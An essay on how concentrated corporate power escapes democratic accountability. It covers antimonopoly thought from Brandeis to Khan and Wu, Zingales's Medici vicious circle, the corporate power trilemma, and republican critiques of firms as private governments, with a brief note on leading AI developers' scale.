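# Concentrated Corporate Power and Democracy: How Large Firms Escape Accountability and What Can Check Them

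## What corporate power is and how it can be held to account

Corporate power is the ability of companies to shape other people's choices and circumstances at their own discretion, roughly as Rector defines it in *Corporate Power. A Problem for Liberal Legitimacy* (2021). Most people in rich countries buy their food, medicine and news from companies and work for one. That dependence becomes a problem for democracy when a company grows strong enough to sway the governments and publics that should be able to restrain it. Political philosophers, economists and lawyers have proposed keeping firms small, making them answer to more people, or trusting markets and worrying about the state instead. The companies that build the most advanced AI are the newest case, but most of these ideas were developed with older industries in mind.

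The worry that wealth brings political power is older than the business corporation. In the tenth century a Byzantine emperor forbade poor peasants to sell their land to nobles, as Bennett, Brouwer and Claassen recount in *The Wealth-Power Nexus*. He said he was protecting the peasants, but more likely he wanted to keep land away from aristocrats who could challenge him. Rulers and republicans both assumed that wealth and political power would end up in the same hands. European liberals later tried to separate the two. They held that people ought to act for the common interest in the public sphere of law and government, but may pursue their own interests in the private sphere of property and trade.

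A corporation is a private business, but only a state can create one. The law treats it as a person that can own property and outlive its founders, and limited liability protects its shareholders from its debts. Investors can therefore pool far more capital than they would risk in an ordinary partnership. The eighteenth-century English jurist William Blackstone held that these privileges depended on the company serving an identifiable public good. According to Rector, that condition faded as industry came to dominate nineteenth-century economies, and incorporation became a means to private gain.

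### Kinds of corporate power

Every firm has economic power. A bakery decides what to bake, when to open, whom to hire and what to tell them to do, and those decisions affect its customers, staff and suppliers. Bennett and Claassen (2022), in *The Corporate Power Trilemma*, distinguish this from market power, which is economic power that a firm can use with some discretion. In the economist's model of perfect competition, a firm has no discretion because it would lose all its customers if it charged a penny above the going price. A firm with market power can raise its price, lose some customers and still make money. Market power depends on the structure of the market, and a firm's size is at best a clue to it. The only bakery in a remote village has market power, while an airline with hundreds of planes may have little on a route that six rivals also fly.

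Political power is a firm's ability to shape laws, their enforcement or who holds office. Bennett and colleagues give the example of Walmart, the American retailer, which spent between $6 million and $8 million a year on lobbying over about a decade, including for the federal food-stamp programme, which helps poor Americans buy groceries. Walmart takes in about $13 billion from food stamps, a good part of it from its own employees. Firms also gain political power by doing the state's work. In weak states some provide health care and education, and internationally they help write the standards for their own industries.

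A firm can have influence without lobbyists. Structural power comes from a government's dependence on a firm's investment, jobs or services. A finance minister who drops a planned tax because she expects factories to move abroad has yielded to structural power, even if no company asked her to. Informational power is control over what others can know about a firm, or over what they see, read and are told. Rector considers the gravest example to be the fossil-fuel industry's funding of press campaigns that denied climate science.

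These kinds of power can reinforce one another. A company may lobby for an advantage, use it to gain market power, and spend the extra profit on more lobbying. Bennett and Claassen give two reasons to expect this. A firm with few competitors has more money to spend on politics, and it can keep the benefits it wins because there are few rivals to compete them away.

Not everyone would accept the whole list. Bennett and colleagues describe a libertarian view on which power exists in the economy only where there is force or fraud, so a worker who signs a bad contract has still consented to it. The usual economic view adds market power, and perhaps pollution and hidden information. On a radical view, property is itself a kind of power, so unequal holdings make people unequal in power even when they trade peacefully. Political power is less disputed, since a libertarian can object as strongly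 as a socialist to a company that writes its own subsidy.

### Accountability, exit and voice

Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability more narrowly than everyday speech, where "accountable" often means little more than "well behaved". An actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. This definition lets us check whether an actor is accountable. Bovens had European public bodies in mind, but it fits companies too. We can apply it by asking to whom a firm must answer, for what, and with what sanction. A drug company answers to a medicines regulator for the safety of its products, and the regulator can take them off the market. It answers to shareholders for its profits, and they can replace the board. It may answer to nobody for its decision to research one disease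 and neglect another.

A company that posts a report on its website is transparent, but it does not meet this test unless somebody can question the report and act on it. Orders, financial incentives and laws direct conduct, and Bovens classes them as control. They amount to accountability only where someone has to explain what they did. The sanction can be informal, and it need only be possible. Ombudsmen in many countries obtain redress without the power to punish, and bad publicity can end a career. In large organisations, so many people contribute to a decision that outsiders cannot tell whom to blame, which Bovens calls the problem of many hands. Courts often address this problem by holding the organisation itself liable.

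In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways people can press an organisation. They can leave, which he called exit, or they can complain and organise to change it, which he called voice. He thought economists had neglected voice, and gave the example of Milton Friedman's case for school vouchers, which would let parents express their views of a school "directly" by moving their children to another one. Hirschman replied that someone without Friedman's training might think the direct way to express a view was to say it. Exit can also weaken voice. When the parents who care most about a bad school take their children out, the school loses the people most likely to complain, which its officials may welcome.

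Customers put pressure on a firm mostly by no longer buying from it. Staff can resign, strike or speak out. Investors can vote against the board or sell their shares, which lowers the price and exposes the managers to a takeover. Journalists can reveal what a firm would rather hide, though they depend on others to act on it. Courts can award damages and order a firm to change its practices, and regulators can inspect it, fine it or refuse it a licence. Voters influence a company only indirectly, by electing the people who write the laws it must follow and appoint its regulators.

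Only some of this is accountability in Bovens's sense. A court can demand an explanation and punish a bad one, but a customer who switches brands doesn't ask for one, and the firm may never learn why its sales fell. Exit can still discipline a firm severely if people have somewhere else to go. People who live beside a chemical plant or in a town with one employer often cannot leave, so they must rely on voice. Theorists disagree about how effective voice is by itself. William Roberts Clark, Matt Golder and Sona Golder concluded from a formal model in 2017 that it is effective only when the person complaining could leave. Yet people sometimes organise because they cannot leave. For example, protests have often followed when governments raised the price of fuel, which most households have to buy.

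### Why it matters who decides

Many democrats would object to a very powerful firm even if it paid generously, sold cheaply and told the truth, though someone who judges institutions by their results would have little to complain about. Rector compares people under such a firm to a slave whose master treats him very well, or to the wife in Ibsen's *A Doll's House*, whose husband indulges her. Both live comfortably but depend on someone else's will, which republican philosophers call domination. The comparison is harsh because, unlike a slave, a customer or an employee can usually leave, but it illustrates that a relationship can be unjust even when it brings material benefits.

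A second argument is based on democracy. In the liberal ideal that Bennett and colleagues describe, citizens can leave business to private interests because political power is supposed to belong to institutions that answer to citizens. If a company begins to exercise political power, the demand for democratic control applies to the company too, even if it decides wisely. Rector makes a similar argument about legislators. A legislator may have good independent reasons to vote as a corporate donor wishes. But if she votes that way because of the donation, she is responding to the donor's power rather than to those reasons, and citizens who notice may doubt that they are the source of the law.

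### The corporate power trilemma

People who agree that corporate power is objectionable may still disagree about what to do. Bennett and Claassen complain that political theorists nearly always propose democratic control of the firm, when there are at least two other options. A society can accept powerful firms, make firms compete so that they become less powerful, or make them accountable. Each strategy in its pure form gives up one of three goals: a balance of power between the firm and everyone else, economies of scale (the savings from producing in large volume), and low agency costs (the losses that arise when some people act on behalf of others who cannot fully direct or monitor them).

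Making firms accountable raises agency costs. "Accountable" has a narrower meaning here than in Bovens. It means giving more of the people a firm affects a say in running it. In the model case, the law gives all of them representation on the board, and in a weaker version it gives only workers representation. *Our Corporate Overlords*, Bennett and Claassen's short summary on the Journal of Politics blog, mentions Germany's system of co-determination, in which the workers' side fills half the seats on a company's supervisory board. Their account of the costs comes from the legal scholar Henry Hansmann, who argues that costs rise as the people in control become less alike. Investors mostly want returns. When workers, who differ among themselves in skill and security, and then customers join them, the board has more disputes to settle and each group finds it harder to monitor the managers.

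Their evidence is that investors control most firms, and that when others do, as with dairies owned by their suppliers, the owners tend to be unusually similar. Other scholars dispute Hansmann's account, and workers may own few firms simply because they lack the money to buy them. Firms can also get around worker ownership by outsourcing jobs. The British retailer John Lewis belongs to its workers, who get discounted gyms and holiday homes, but its cleaners get neither because outside contractors employ them.

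Competition can sacrifice economies of scale. Bennett and Claassen imagine a government that splits a monopoly electricity supplier into several companies. The new companies have to compete, but their four small power plants cost more to run per unit of electricity than the one big plant they replaced. Splitting up a social media network would cause a different loss, because people get more from a network when more people use it. If a firm has grown beyond its most efficient size, a society can break it up without losing economies of scale.

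The remaining strategy, accepting powerful firms, keeps both efficiencies but gives up the balance of power. Shareholders as a group then have more power over other people than other people have over them. One defence of this strategy is that the alternatives might equalise power by making everybody poorer, including the workers and customers the reformers wanted to help.

Bennett and Claassen draw the choice as a triangle whose corners are pure strategies and whose sides are goals. The closer a policy lies to a side, the better it serves that goal. The accountability corner touches the sides for power balance and economies of scale, and is farthest from the side for low agency costs. The competition corner is farthest from economies of scale, and the corner for powerful firms is farthest from power balance. A policy in the middle serves all three goals moderately. If the triangle is equilateral,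 the distances from any point inside it to the three sides add up to the same total, so a policy can move closer to one goal only by moving away from another. Nobody has measured these distances, and the triangle only helps show what each proposal sacrifices.

Privatisation with active regulation is one of the mixed policies. When a state owns an electricity or water company outright, the managers work for the state, which answers to the people, so the company belongs at the accountability corner of the triangle. If the state sells the company but appoints a regulator to supervise it closely, the regulator still directs it to some extent, and rivals may now enter the market. Bennett and Claassen therefore treat the policy as a compromise between accountability and competition, which puts it along the power-balance side of the triangle. It carries some agency costs and loses some economies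 of scale. If the regulator is weak and no rivals appear, the company will move towards the corner for powerful firms.

Where a society should settle depends on values as well as facts. People who care only about total welfare can still disagree about how much each goal adds to it. In the 2000s, for example, European and American competition authorities both judged Microsoft by the welfare of consumers, but the Europeans took a harder line because they made different predictions. People who also care about income equality have a further reason to move towards the power-balance side, since shareholders tend to be richer than the other people a firm affects. Those who think unequal power is bad in itself will want to move further that way.

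Bennett and Claassen take the level of regulation as given and apply the trilemma to whatever power firms have left once attempts at regulation are exhausted. On their view, a state that leaves firms large and in the hands of investors therefore does not escape the trilemma by forbidding harms with safety standards, pollution limits and caps on campaign money. They concede that one could instead count rules as a form of accountability, because the state has to monitor and enforce them and the costs of doing so overlap with agency costs. They also observe that concern about corporate power has risen while the regulatory state has grown.

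This answer mostly sets the objection aside without refuting it. If good rules left firms with little power, the trilemma would have little to apply to. The historical observation is also weak evidence, since firms might have become even more powerful without the rules. Bennett and Claassen's discussion of lobbying supports a better reply. Legislators make rules under pressure from the companies that must obey them, so a society that relies on rules still needs a way to keep those companies from shaping them.

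Other solutions to the trilemma are only partial. Managers might choose not to exploit their firm's power, which could satisfy people who care about results but not those who object to depending on managers' goodwill. New technology might make small producers efficient, as Uber and Airbnb did for individual drivers and hosts, but the platforms themselves then became concentrated. A government can cut tariffs to expose a protected national company to foreign competition without making it smaller. Bennett and Claassen think the trilemma still holds in many real cases. They expect any solution to need continued effort, because the people who profit from corporate power will try to win it back.

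### The leading AI companies

A frontier AI developer is a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. In late 2026 the strongest publicly available models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, come from Chinese developers and are some months behind. Benjamin Todd, in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), put the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at a yearly rate of $100 billion by July. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its September *DevDay 2026 Recap*. Google's parent company, Alphabet, said in October that its Gemini app had passed a billion monthly users, according to the trade publication PPC Land. Google can also fund its AI work from its older search and advertising business.

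## The case for breaking up or limiting large firms

The antimonopoly tradition holds that a democracy should stop companies from becoming powerful enough to sway its government. Supporters doubt that rules can restrain a company that large, because it will help write them. They would rather block its mergers, split it up or keep it out of other lines of business.

### Brandeis and the curse of bigness

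Louis Brandeis, a Boston business lawyer who joined the US Supreme Court in 1916, gave the tradition its best-known arguments. In 1911 he argued that a corporation may be too large to be efficient, and that even an efficient one may be too large for a people "who desire to be free" (quoted in Wu, *The Curse of Bigness*, 2018). The second claim is bolder because it would justify even a break-up that raised prices.

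Brandeis based the first claim largely on the railroads. The New Haven Railroad, an ally of the banker J. P. Morgan, took over nearly all of New England's transport. In *Other People's Money*, Brandeis calculated that the railroad's capital liabilities rose from about $80 million in 1899 to $426 million in 1913, while its network shrank by 20 miles. More than half of the increase went to buying stakes in 121 other companies. Wu recounts that wrecks and delays followed, federal investigators found accounting fraud and illicit payments, and the company went broke and dissolved into its main parts. But one badly run railroad can't show that large companies are usually inefficient. Brandeis also had a stake in the dispute, since many of his clients owned the kind of small business that the mergers threatened.

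He developed the second claim as a judge. In 1931 Florida began charging shop owners a licence fee that rose with the number of shops they owned, and the Supreme Court struck the law down two years later. Brandeis (1933), in his dissent, recalled that American states had once limited the size of every business corporation. Until 1881, for example, New York allowed most of them no more than $2 million in capital. The states gave up these limits because companies could incorporate in New Jersey and pay their fees there instead, not because the states had decided the limits were a mistake. By the 1930s, Brandeis wrote, 200 companies directly controlled about a quarter of the national wealth, and some corporations were able "to dominate the state".

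Justice William Douglas made the point about freedom in a 1948 dissent on a steel merger, applying the republican objection to domination to an industry. Khan (2018) quotes the dissent at length in *The Ideological Roots of America's Market Power Problem*. Douglas thought it irrelevant that the men who ran the steel industry were respectable and public-spirited. He argued that so much power over the economy belonged with elected representatives, and that industrial power should be scattered into many hands.

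### The Medici vicious circle

Brandeis said less about how economic power becomes political power. *Towards a Political Theory of the Firm* (Zingales, 2017) proposes a mechanism in which a company uses money to gain political power, then uses that power to make more money. Zingales calls this the Medici vicious circle, after the banking family that came to rule Florence.

Market power increases a company's ability to influence politics. A company with few competitors has more to spend on lobbyists, and it can make promises that officials believe. Where bribes are illegal, companies may instead reward officials with jobs after they leave government, but a promised job is worth little if the company may not survive. Zingales observes that JPMorgan Chase could make credible offers during the 2008 financial crisis, while Citigroup could not because people doubted it would survive.

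Citigroup was created in 1998 by a merger between a bank and an insurance company, a combination that American law then prohibited. Robert Rubin, the Treasury secretary, worked to persuade his fellow Democrats to change the law. He left office in July 1999, the day after the House of Representatives passed its version of the bill, and by October he had a job at Citigroup that paid $15 million a year with no operating responsibility. Zingales gives no evidence that anyone had promised Rubin the job, but his argument doesn't depend on a promise, since officials can see for themselves which companies will be able to hire them.

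Market power also increases a company's need for political influence, for reasons set out in ProMarket, the online magazine of the research centre Zingales directs. A monopolist charges more than it costs to make one more unit. A government can take part of the difference without reducing the quantity produced, and can tell voters that it is correcting an abuse. A monopolist therefore has more to fear from politicians than a bakery with many competitors, which has no such margin to lose.

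A company can use its political influence to protect the market power that gave it that influence, for example by getting a law that keeps competitors out. Zingales asks whether it is a coincidence that Congress extended copyright whenever Disney's rights to Mickey Mouse were about to expire. He sees no public purpose in the extensions, because longer copyright cannot encourage dead authors to write more. But this kind of influence can lapse. Congress did not grant another extension, and the earliest version of Mickey Mouse entered the public domain in 2024.

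Zingales does not object to temporary market power, which rewards innovation. Blockbuster, the video-rental chain, seemed unassailable until it lost its customers to online films. Mordecai Kurz, a Stanford economist writing for Project Syndicate in 2024, is less confident that new technology will displace today's leaders. He argues that a race to develop a technology produces one or two winners, who then keep their lead by updating their products, buying potential rivals and surrounding their inventions with patents.

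Kurz measures market power by the share of corporate income left over after wages and a market rate of interest on capital. That share reached 31% in the first Gilded Age, from 1870 to 1914, and about 25% since 1981. It may include rewards for taking risks and for investing in research or brands, so it does not measure market power alone. Kurz also blames market power for the inequality that has turned many Americans against their political system, but he names automation and globalisation as causes too, and his article does not separate the effects of the three.

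### What strengthens or weakens the circle

Zingales argues that how far the circle goes depends on a country's institutions, including where political power comes from. In most autocracies it comes from control of the army and police, while in a democracy it comes from broad consent expressed in elections. A company that wants power in a democracy therefore has to influence voters or the people they elect.

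The media therefore matter a great deal, but companies as well as governments can censor them. Companies can do this by owning newspapers, lending to them or withdrawing their advertising, which Zingales thinks is especially common in small countries where a few well-connected families control the news. Campaign funding involves a similar balance, since private donations give companies and the rich more influence, while public funding gives more control to the politicians who distribute it. He regards a mixture of capped donations and public money as an attempt at compromise.

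Courts and prosecutors can interrupt the circle if they are independent of both politicians and business. Ideology also matters because it determines what politicians can do without embarrassment. Zingales believes American companies gained influence when Democrats became less hostile to business, because neither party then suffered much politically for seeming too friendly to it.

A company also has more influence if it employs most of the specialists in a field, or if it can attach its interests to a noble cause, as the mortgage company Fannie Mae did with home ownership. The main employer in a town has political influence even if it sells its products in a competitive market elsewhere. Antitrust law could easily miss this structural power because it focuses on market power over customers or suppliers.

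Zingales's ideal is a "goldilocks" balance between companies and the state, in which business still has a voice. If the state is too weak, it cannot protect property, and companies may hire private forces to do so. If it is too strong, it will be tempted to seize what companies own or earn. Companies that are too strong write the rules of property for themselves. He places the Soviet Union at one extreme, where political power had taken over economic power, and King Leopold's private rule of the Congo at the other. He thinks the Scandinavian countries today and the United States in the late twentieth century come closest to the balance because of their impartial civil services and competitive markets. Limiting large firms will not produce that balance by itself if the state is corrupt.

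### Why fewer firms might lobby more

A company also considers how much of the benefit it can keep. The economist Mancur Olson argued in the 1960s that small, organised groups tend to defeat large, disorganised ones, because everyone in a group benefits from successful lobbying whether or not they helped pay for it. Wu imagines a tax cut worth $500 to each of 100 million middle-class Americans. Together they would gain $50 billion, but no individual would spend $50 million on lobbying to save $500.

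The same reasoning applies to companies. To use invented numbers, suppose a new rule would be worth $100 million to an industry and would cost $15 million in lobbying to pass. A monopolist that paid for the lobbying would come out $85 million ahead. If ten equal firms shared the industry, each would gain only $10 million from the rule, so a firm that paid the whole bill would lose $5 million, and none would act alone. All ten would profit if they split the cost at $1.5 million each, but each would do even better by letting the other nine pay.

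In this example, a firm will lobby alone only if its share of the benefit exceeds 15%. Six equal firms would each get about 17%, just above that threshold, but each would still prefer that another paid. An industry with one large firm and many small ones might also lobby, because a firm with 40% of the benefit would gain $25 million after costs. The largest firm's share can therefore matter more than the number of firms.

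Researchers can test this argument by checking whether concentrated industries lobby more, other things being equal. Trade associations may blur the pattern because they let many small firms share the cost of lobbying. They can attract members by offering benefits, such as training or legal advice, that only dues-paying firms receive. Wu's own main example is an industry with many companies rather than a monopoly. He reports that drug makers spent $116 million in 2003 to persuade Congress to bar Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, from negotiating drug prices, a ban he values at $90 billion a year to the industry. Congress partly reversed the ban in 2022, when it allowed Medicare to negotiate the prices of some drugs.

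A merger may reduce spending on lobbying. Two companies that used to lobby against each other no longer need to, so lower spending may hide a gain in influence. Zingales adds that large companies spend surprisingly little. By his figures, Google spent $16 million on lobbying in 2014, when its revenues were $80 billion. He compares a powerful company to a Mafia boss who rarely has to carry out a threat, and concludes that we should judge corporate power by what companies get rather than what they spend. This warning is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because low spending could then mean either weakness or great strength.

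### The East India Company

Zingales's most extreme example is the English East India Company. In 1600 the Crown gave it a monopoly of trade with Asia for 15 years. When Parliament later chartered a competitor, some of the company's shareholders bought enough of the new company to force a merger. The company then lent the Treasury £3.2 million, and in return the government renewed the monopoly. The renewal was supposed to last only a few years, but the company won repeated extensions through lobbying and bribery. It kept its monopoly on most goods until 1813 and on tea until 1833.

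The consequences were far worse in Asia than in Britain. By 1764 the company effectively ruled Bengal, where it monopolised the grain trade and forbade local merchants to store rice in case of a bad harvest. Drought struck in 1769, and a year later the company raised its already heavy tax on land. According to Zingales, the famine that followed killed more than 10 million people, one Bengali in three. After 1813 the company pushed exports of Bengali opium to China, and Britain later fought two wars to keep that trade open.

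This history contains every step of the circle. The company's profits paid for loans and bribes, which protected the monopoly that produced the profits. It eventually gained the power to tax people who had no vote in Britain and could not leave. But the state had granted the monopoly. Adam Smith, whom Zingales quotes, thought that companies of this kind were so badly run that they seldom succeeded without an exclusive privilege. People who fear the state more than business can therefore cite the company as evidence for their view. A modern company that wins its customers in an open market is a different case, at least until it persuades a government to keep competitors out.

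### What antimonopoly reformers propose

In the 2010s a group of scholars, lawyers and journalists revived Brandeis's ideas. Lina Khan's *The New Brandeis Movement* connects them to the older American aim, associated with James Madison, of distributing power democratically. In 2021 Khan became head of the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two federal antitrust agencies.

Advocates of breaking up or limiting large firms first want to stop companies from buying their competitors. According to Kurz, mergers turned more than 2,000 American firms into 157 large ones between 1895 and 1904. Wu would ban any merger that left an industry with fewer than four major firms, and would apply a stricter standard to deals worth more than $6 billion. He also wants regulators to give more weight to competition that has not yet developed. American and European authorities let Facebook buy Instagram and WhatsApp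 partly because it was hard to prove that either would have become a serious rival.

Wu favours breaking up companies that are already dominant. A regulator that leaves a monopoly intact and orders it to change its behaviour has to watch it for years, while a break-up changes the owners' incentives and needs less supervision afterwards. In Britain, an investigation that began in 2007 led to the separation of Heathrow, Gatwick and Stansted airports, which had belonged to one company. Wu reports that service and efficiency improved. He thought Facebook could also give up Instagram and WhatsApp with little harm to the public, although in 2025 a federal judge ruled against the government's attempt to force this. A company whose products share engineers, data and computers would be harder to split than a group of airports, each with its own runways and staff.

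Another approach is to restrict which businesses one company may combine. In 1933 the Glass-Steagall Act separated commercial banks, which take deposits, from investment banks, which trade and issue securities. A 1935 law broke up pyramids of companies that controlled electricity and gas suppliers. The case for separation is partly economic, since a firm that runs a market and also sells in it can favour its own goods. Khan worries that online platforms can squeeze the businesses that depend on them in this way. Separation also has a political purpose, because it prevents a firm from using its power in one industry to gain power in another.

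Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026) extends this reasoning to AI. It identifies data, computing power and the models themselves as bottlenecks that a few companies could control. Three companies hold roughly two-thirds of the world's cloud computing capacity, and each is also trying to lead in AI, so they could decide which of their competitors get to grow. The paper mainly proposes guaranteeing access to these resources. It argues for more competition among businesses that use AI, but does not settle whether the most capable models are safe to distribute widely.

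All these measures can sacrifice economies of scale, as Bennett and Claassen's trilemma predicts. Zingales supports more aggressive antitrust enforcement, along with stricter rules on officials who take industry jobs, greater openness from companies, and independent media. He suspects greater public awareness of the danger may matter more than any of these.

### The dispute over consumer welfare

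American law already contains most of the powers these reformers want to use. Congress passed the main antitrust statutes between 1890 and 1950, and Khan argues that it meant them to disperse private power as well as to keep prices down. Senator Estes Kefauver, a sponsor of the 1950 merger law, warned that monopoly would lead to fascism or the nationalisation of industry. Until the 1970s, officials could often challenge a merger simply because it left too few competitors.

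Scholars of the Chicago School, a group of economists and lawyers associated with the University of Chicago, persuaded the courts to judge mergers and business practices more narrowly, by their effect on consumer welfare. In practice, that usually meant prices and output. Robert Bork and Ward Bowman argued in the 1960s that growing concentration was usually a sign of efficiency, because large firms could make more with the same resources. In their view, competition was valuable only as a means to efficiency.

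Under this standard, a company's political power does not count. A merger that made groceries slightly cheaper could pass even if the new company became the most powerful lobbyist in the country. Economic harm also became harder to prove. Wu complains that the case over the 2018 merger of AT&T and Time Warner turned on whether cable customers might pay an extra 45 cents a month. Judge Frank Easterbrook influentially argued that courts should be cautious because competitors will eventually erode a monopoly that a court wrongly permits, while the benefit of a useful practice it wrongly forbids may be lost for good. Khan replies that dominant firms often keep competitors out for a long time. According to figures Zingales cites, the federal agencies brought an average of 15.7 monopolisation cases a year between 1970 and 1999 and 2.8 between 2000 and 2014.

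Scholars disagree about why the law changed. Khan emphasises the Chicago School's ideas. In *The Political Economy of the Decline of Antitrust Enforcement*, Lancieri, Posner and Zingales (2022) find little sign that those ideas mattered except where they suited big business. They attribute the decline in enforcement to unelected regulators and judges, and believe that large companies influenced it behind the scenes. If they are right, the decline is an example of the Medici circle, because companies weakened the law that was supposed to keep them small. The legal scholar Eleanor Fox, replying in ProMarket, praised their evidence of corporate influence but rejected the suggestion that judges and regulators had been insincere when they promised to uphold antitrust law.

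Defenders of the consumer-welfare standard say it makes the law predictable. Judge Douglas Ginsburg, whom Wu quotes, doubts that Congress intended the standard, but he complains that earlier courts chose freely among conflicting values. In *Tim Wu's Morality Play*, Alec Stapp accuses Wu of wanting to return to the days when an antitrust official could act like a frontier sheriff, beating up a few people without sifting the evidence.

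Wu answers that the current standard is unpredictable too, because each side hires economists who disagree. He would have courts ask whether a company's conduct promotes or suppresses competition, so they would not have to calculate its effect on welfare or measure political power. Wu accepts that economic considerations should decide individual cases, but wants the political danger to influence how vigorously officials enforce the law overall. That limit is sensible, since a government that could block any merger on political grounds could also punish companies that opposed it. However, a merger that increased a company's political power without harming competition would still be legal.

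### Small firms lobby too

The Florida chain-store tax is awkward for Brandeis's followers. He defended it as a way for citizens to resist concentrated power, but acknowledged that its main aim was to protect independent shopkeepers from competition. He also mentioned the federal laws that protected dairy farmers from margarine. Small retailers had obtained a law that handicapped their larger rivals, possibly at shoppers' expense. Small businesses operate in every electoral district, and politicians may find it easier to help a local shopkeeper than a distant corporation.

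More recent figures also suggest that lobbying is not limited to the largest companies. *Testing Political Antitrust* (McCarty and Shahshahani, 2023) examined lobbying of the US federal government from 1999 to 2017. On average, only about 39% of the hundred firms that spent the most on lobbying were also among the hundred with the highest revenue. Smaller organisations continued to lobby as the economy became more concentrated, and the study found no support for the prediction that economic concentration and lobbying concentration rise together.

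An antimonopolist can reply that small firms have to keep a coalition together. Shopkeepers may agree about chain stores but disagree about wages or taxes, while a large company can pursue whatever its executives choose. It can also threaten to close a factory or offer an official a well-paid job, and neither appears in the lobbying records. This reply is persuasive about large companies' freedom of action, but anyone who makes it concedes that breaking them up would not rid politics of business influence. A dozen successors to a monopoly could form a trade association and ask for the same subsidy. They would find it harder to use their power for a purpose only one owner wanted, such as punishing a politician that owner disliked.

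## The case for making large firms answer to those they affect

Breaking up a company makes it smaller, but shareholders still elect the board of each new company, and workers, customers and neighbours still have no vote. Other reformers would let large firms keep their size and economies of scale if the firms shared control with the people they affect. In terms of the trilemma, these reformers accept higher agency costs in return. Many start from an old idea of freedom that philosophers have revived in recent decades.

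### Freedom and domination

The philosopher Philip Pettit holds that people are free only if nobody dominates them. *Digital Domination* (Hamilton 2025) quotes his 1996 definition, under which one party dominates another if it can interfere, at will and with impunity, in choices the other is in a position to make. This is domination even if the power is never used. *A Dialogue on Republicanism* (Mantzavinos and Pettit 2021) applies this to Nora, the indulged wife in *A Doll's House*. Pettit says she is not free, because the law of the time would let her husband restrict her if he turned against her.

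A benevolent company can dominate people in the same way. Suppose a search engine ranks every website fairly, but its owner could bury a critic's site tomorrow without giving a reason or facing consequences. On Pettit's view, the critic is already dominated, because the site's ranking depends on the owner's goodwill, however kind the executives are. If freedom were only the absence of interference, the critic would lose none until the owner acted.

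Interference can also occur without domination. For example, an alcoholic may thank a friend for locking up the drinks cupboard. Republicans can therefore support laws that restrict companies, provided that citizens control the lawmakers. They call domination by a state *imperium* and domination by private parties *dominium*, and *Republicanism at Work* includes employers among those private parties.

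Pettit's definition would cover almost everybody if it left out the words "with impunity". A neighbour can play the drums all night, but he risks a visit from the council. A baker can refuse to serve someone he dislikes, but he loses a sale. How far a firm dominates people therefore depends on how much it would lose by treating them badly.

### The firm as private government

Anderson (2015), in *Liberty, Equality, and Private Government*, applies this idea to employment. She describes the ordinary American workplace as a dictatorship under the chief executive. In her account, almost everyone must obey a superior whom nobody elected and whose orders can change without notice or appeal. The firm, acting as the government, owns all the means of production and plans the economy centrally. It cannot imprison anyone, so its usual punishment is exile, meaning dismissal.

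For Anderson, a government exists wherever some people can give others orders and punish them for disobeying. It is private to the people under it if its decisions are none of their business. Absolute monarchies were private in this sense, and a club that belongs to its members is public to them. Centuries of struggle made some states public, and Anderson thinks the workplace raises the same problem of private government.

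Her examples show how far an employer's authority can reach. In the early twentieth century, the Ford Motor Company sent inspectors into workers' homes unannounced, and only those who kept a clean house and did not drink could earn its wage of five dollars a day. A century later, Penn State University threatened to charge employees $100 a month if they did not answer a health survey that asked about their sexual conduct and pregnancy plans. American employers can generally dismiss people for any reason the law does not forbid, and Anderson reports that only about half of workers have even partial protection for what they say off duty.

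Early egalitarians hoped free markets would cure this by letting nearly everyone work without a master, like Adam Smith's self-employed butcher, brewer and baker. Anderson argues that the Industrial Revolution ended that hope, partly because steam-powered factories needed more capital than an artisan could raise. She therefore sees a role for law. For example, a ban on dismissing people for their sexual orientation limits the employer's freedom but leaves far more people free to live as they choose.

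Anderson's description fits American law best and is less accurate where employers have to justify dismissals. It also has little to do with size, since a bakery with five employees may be as dictatorial as a company with 500,000. It does not obviously extend to customers, who do not take orders from a shop. It fits better where a firm sets rules for its users and suspends those who break them, as an online marketplace does with the small businesses that sell through it.

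### Corporations as a public grant

Ciepley argues in *Privatizing Sovereignty, Socializing Property* that shareholders do not own the corporation. If he is right, they cannot justify deciding who runs it by saying that it is theirs. A partner who leaves a traditional partnership takes out her share of the assets, whereas a shareholder who wants to leave a corporation can only sell her shares. Her creditors can seize those shares but not the company's factories or bank accounts, because those belong to the corporation itself.

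The board's authority therefore cannot come from the shareholders' property. Ciepley points out that a board starts running the company before it has issued any shares, so the board creates the shareholders. Its authority comes from a charter issued by the state. In an earlier article, *Beyond Public and Private* (2013), he called corporations "franchise governments", which hold public powers but raise their money privately. If he is right, shareholders have no natural claim to be the only voters. Ciepley even asks whether American workers might have a constitutional right to elect the board, since the Constitution guarantees a republican form of government.

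The constitutional suggestion is unlikely to succeed, and the grant of corporate status has become routine. Gevurtz, in *The Complex Dualisms of Corporations and Democracy*, recounts that in 1811 New York began to let manufacturers incorporate by completing formalities, without a special act of the legislature. States adopted such laws partly for democratic reasons, because special charters had favoured people with connections. Gevurtz also warns against concluding that a government may restrict corporations however it likes. The New York Times Company, a corporation, relied on the right to free speech when it published the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War.

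Ciepley's argument is most useful against the claim that any change to the board would be theft from the shareholders. It shows that a legislature may attach conditions to incorporation, but not which conditions would be wise. It applies even to an incorporated corner shop, but not to a billionaire who spends his own money on politics.

### Outcomes that nobody intends

Fuerstein, in *Contesting the Market*, identifies a further threat to democracy that would remain even if every manager meant well. Citizens can challenge a government because argument can change what officials intend and voters can remove them from office, but a market has no intentions to change and nobody to remove. Fuerstein cites malaria, pneumonia, diarrhoea and tuberculosis, which together caused 21% of the world's burden of disease but received 0.31% of spending on health research. No company chose that result; each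 invested where it expected a return, without owing the public an explanation.

Fuerstein believes this leaves people exposed to sudden losses, such as the jobs that disappeared after the 2008 financial crisis, and neglects the needs of those who cannot pay. It also weakens trust in the economy and discourages public debate about what the economy should achieve. He accepts that a market has no will, so nobody has to flatter it as an employee may have to flatter a manager, and in that respect it does not dominate anyone.

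Sharing control of individual firms would not solve this problem. If a poor district cannot support a supermarket that sells fresh food, a worker-owned chain has as much reason to stay away as any other. A firm acting alone can even defeat its own purpose. In Fuerstein's example, musicians price their tickets below the market rate as a favour to fans, but touts buy the tickets and resell them at a profit. The argument applies less to a company with great market power, which can choose differently. If one firm controlled most research on a disease, stopping that research would be the firm's own decision, and the public could ask for its reasons.

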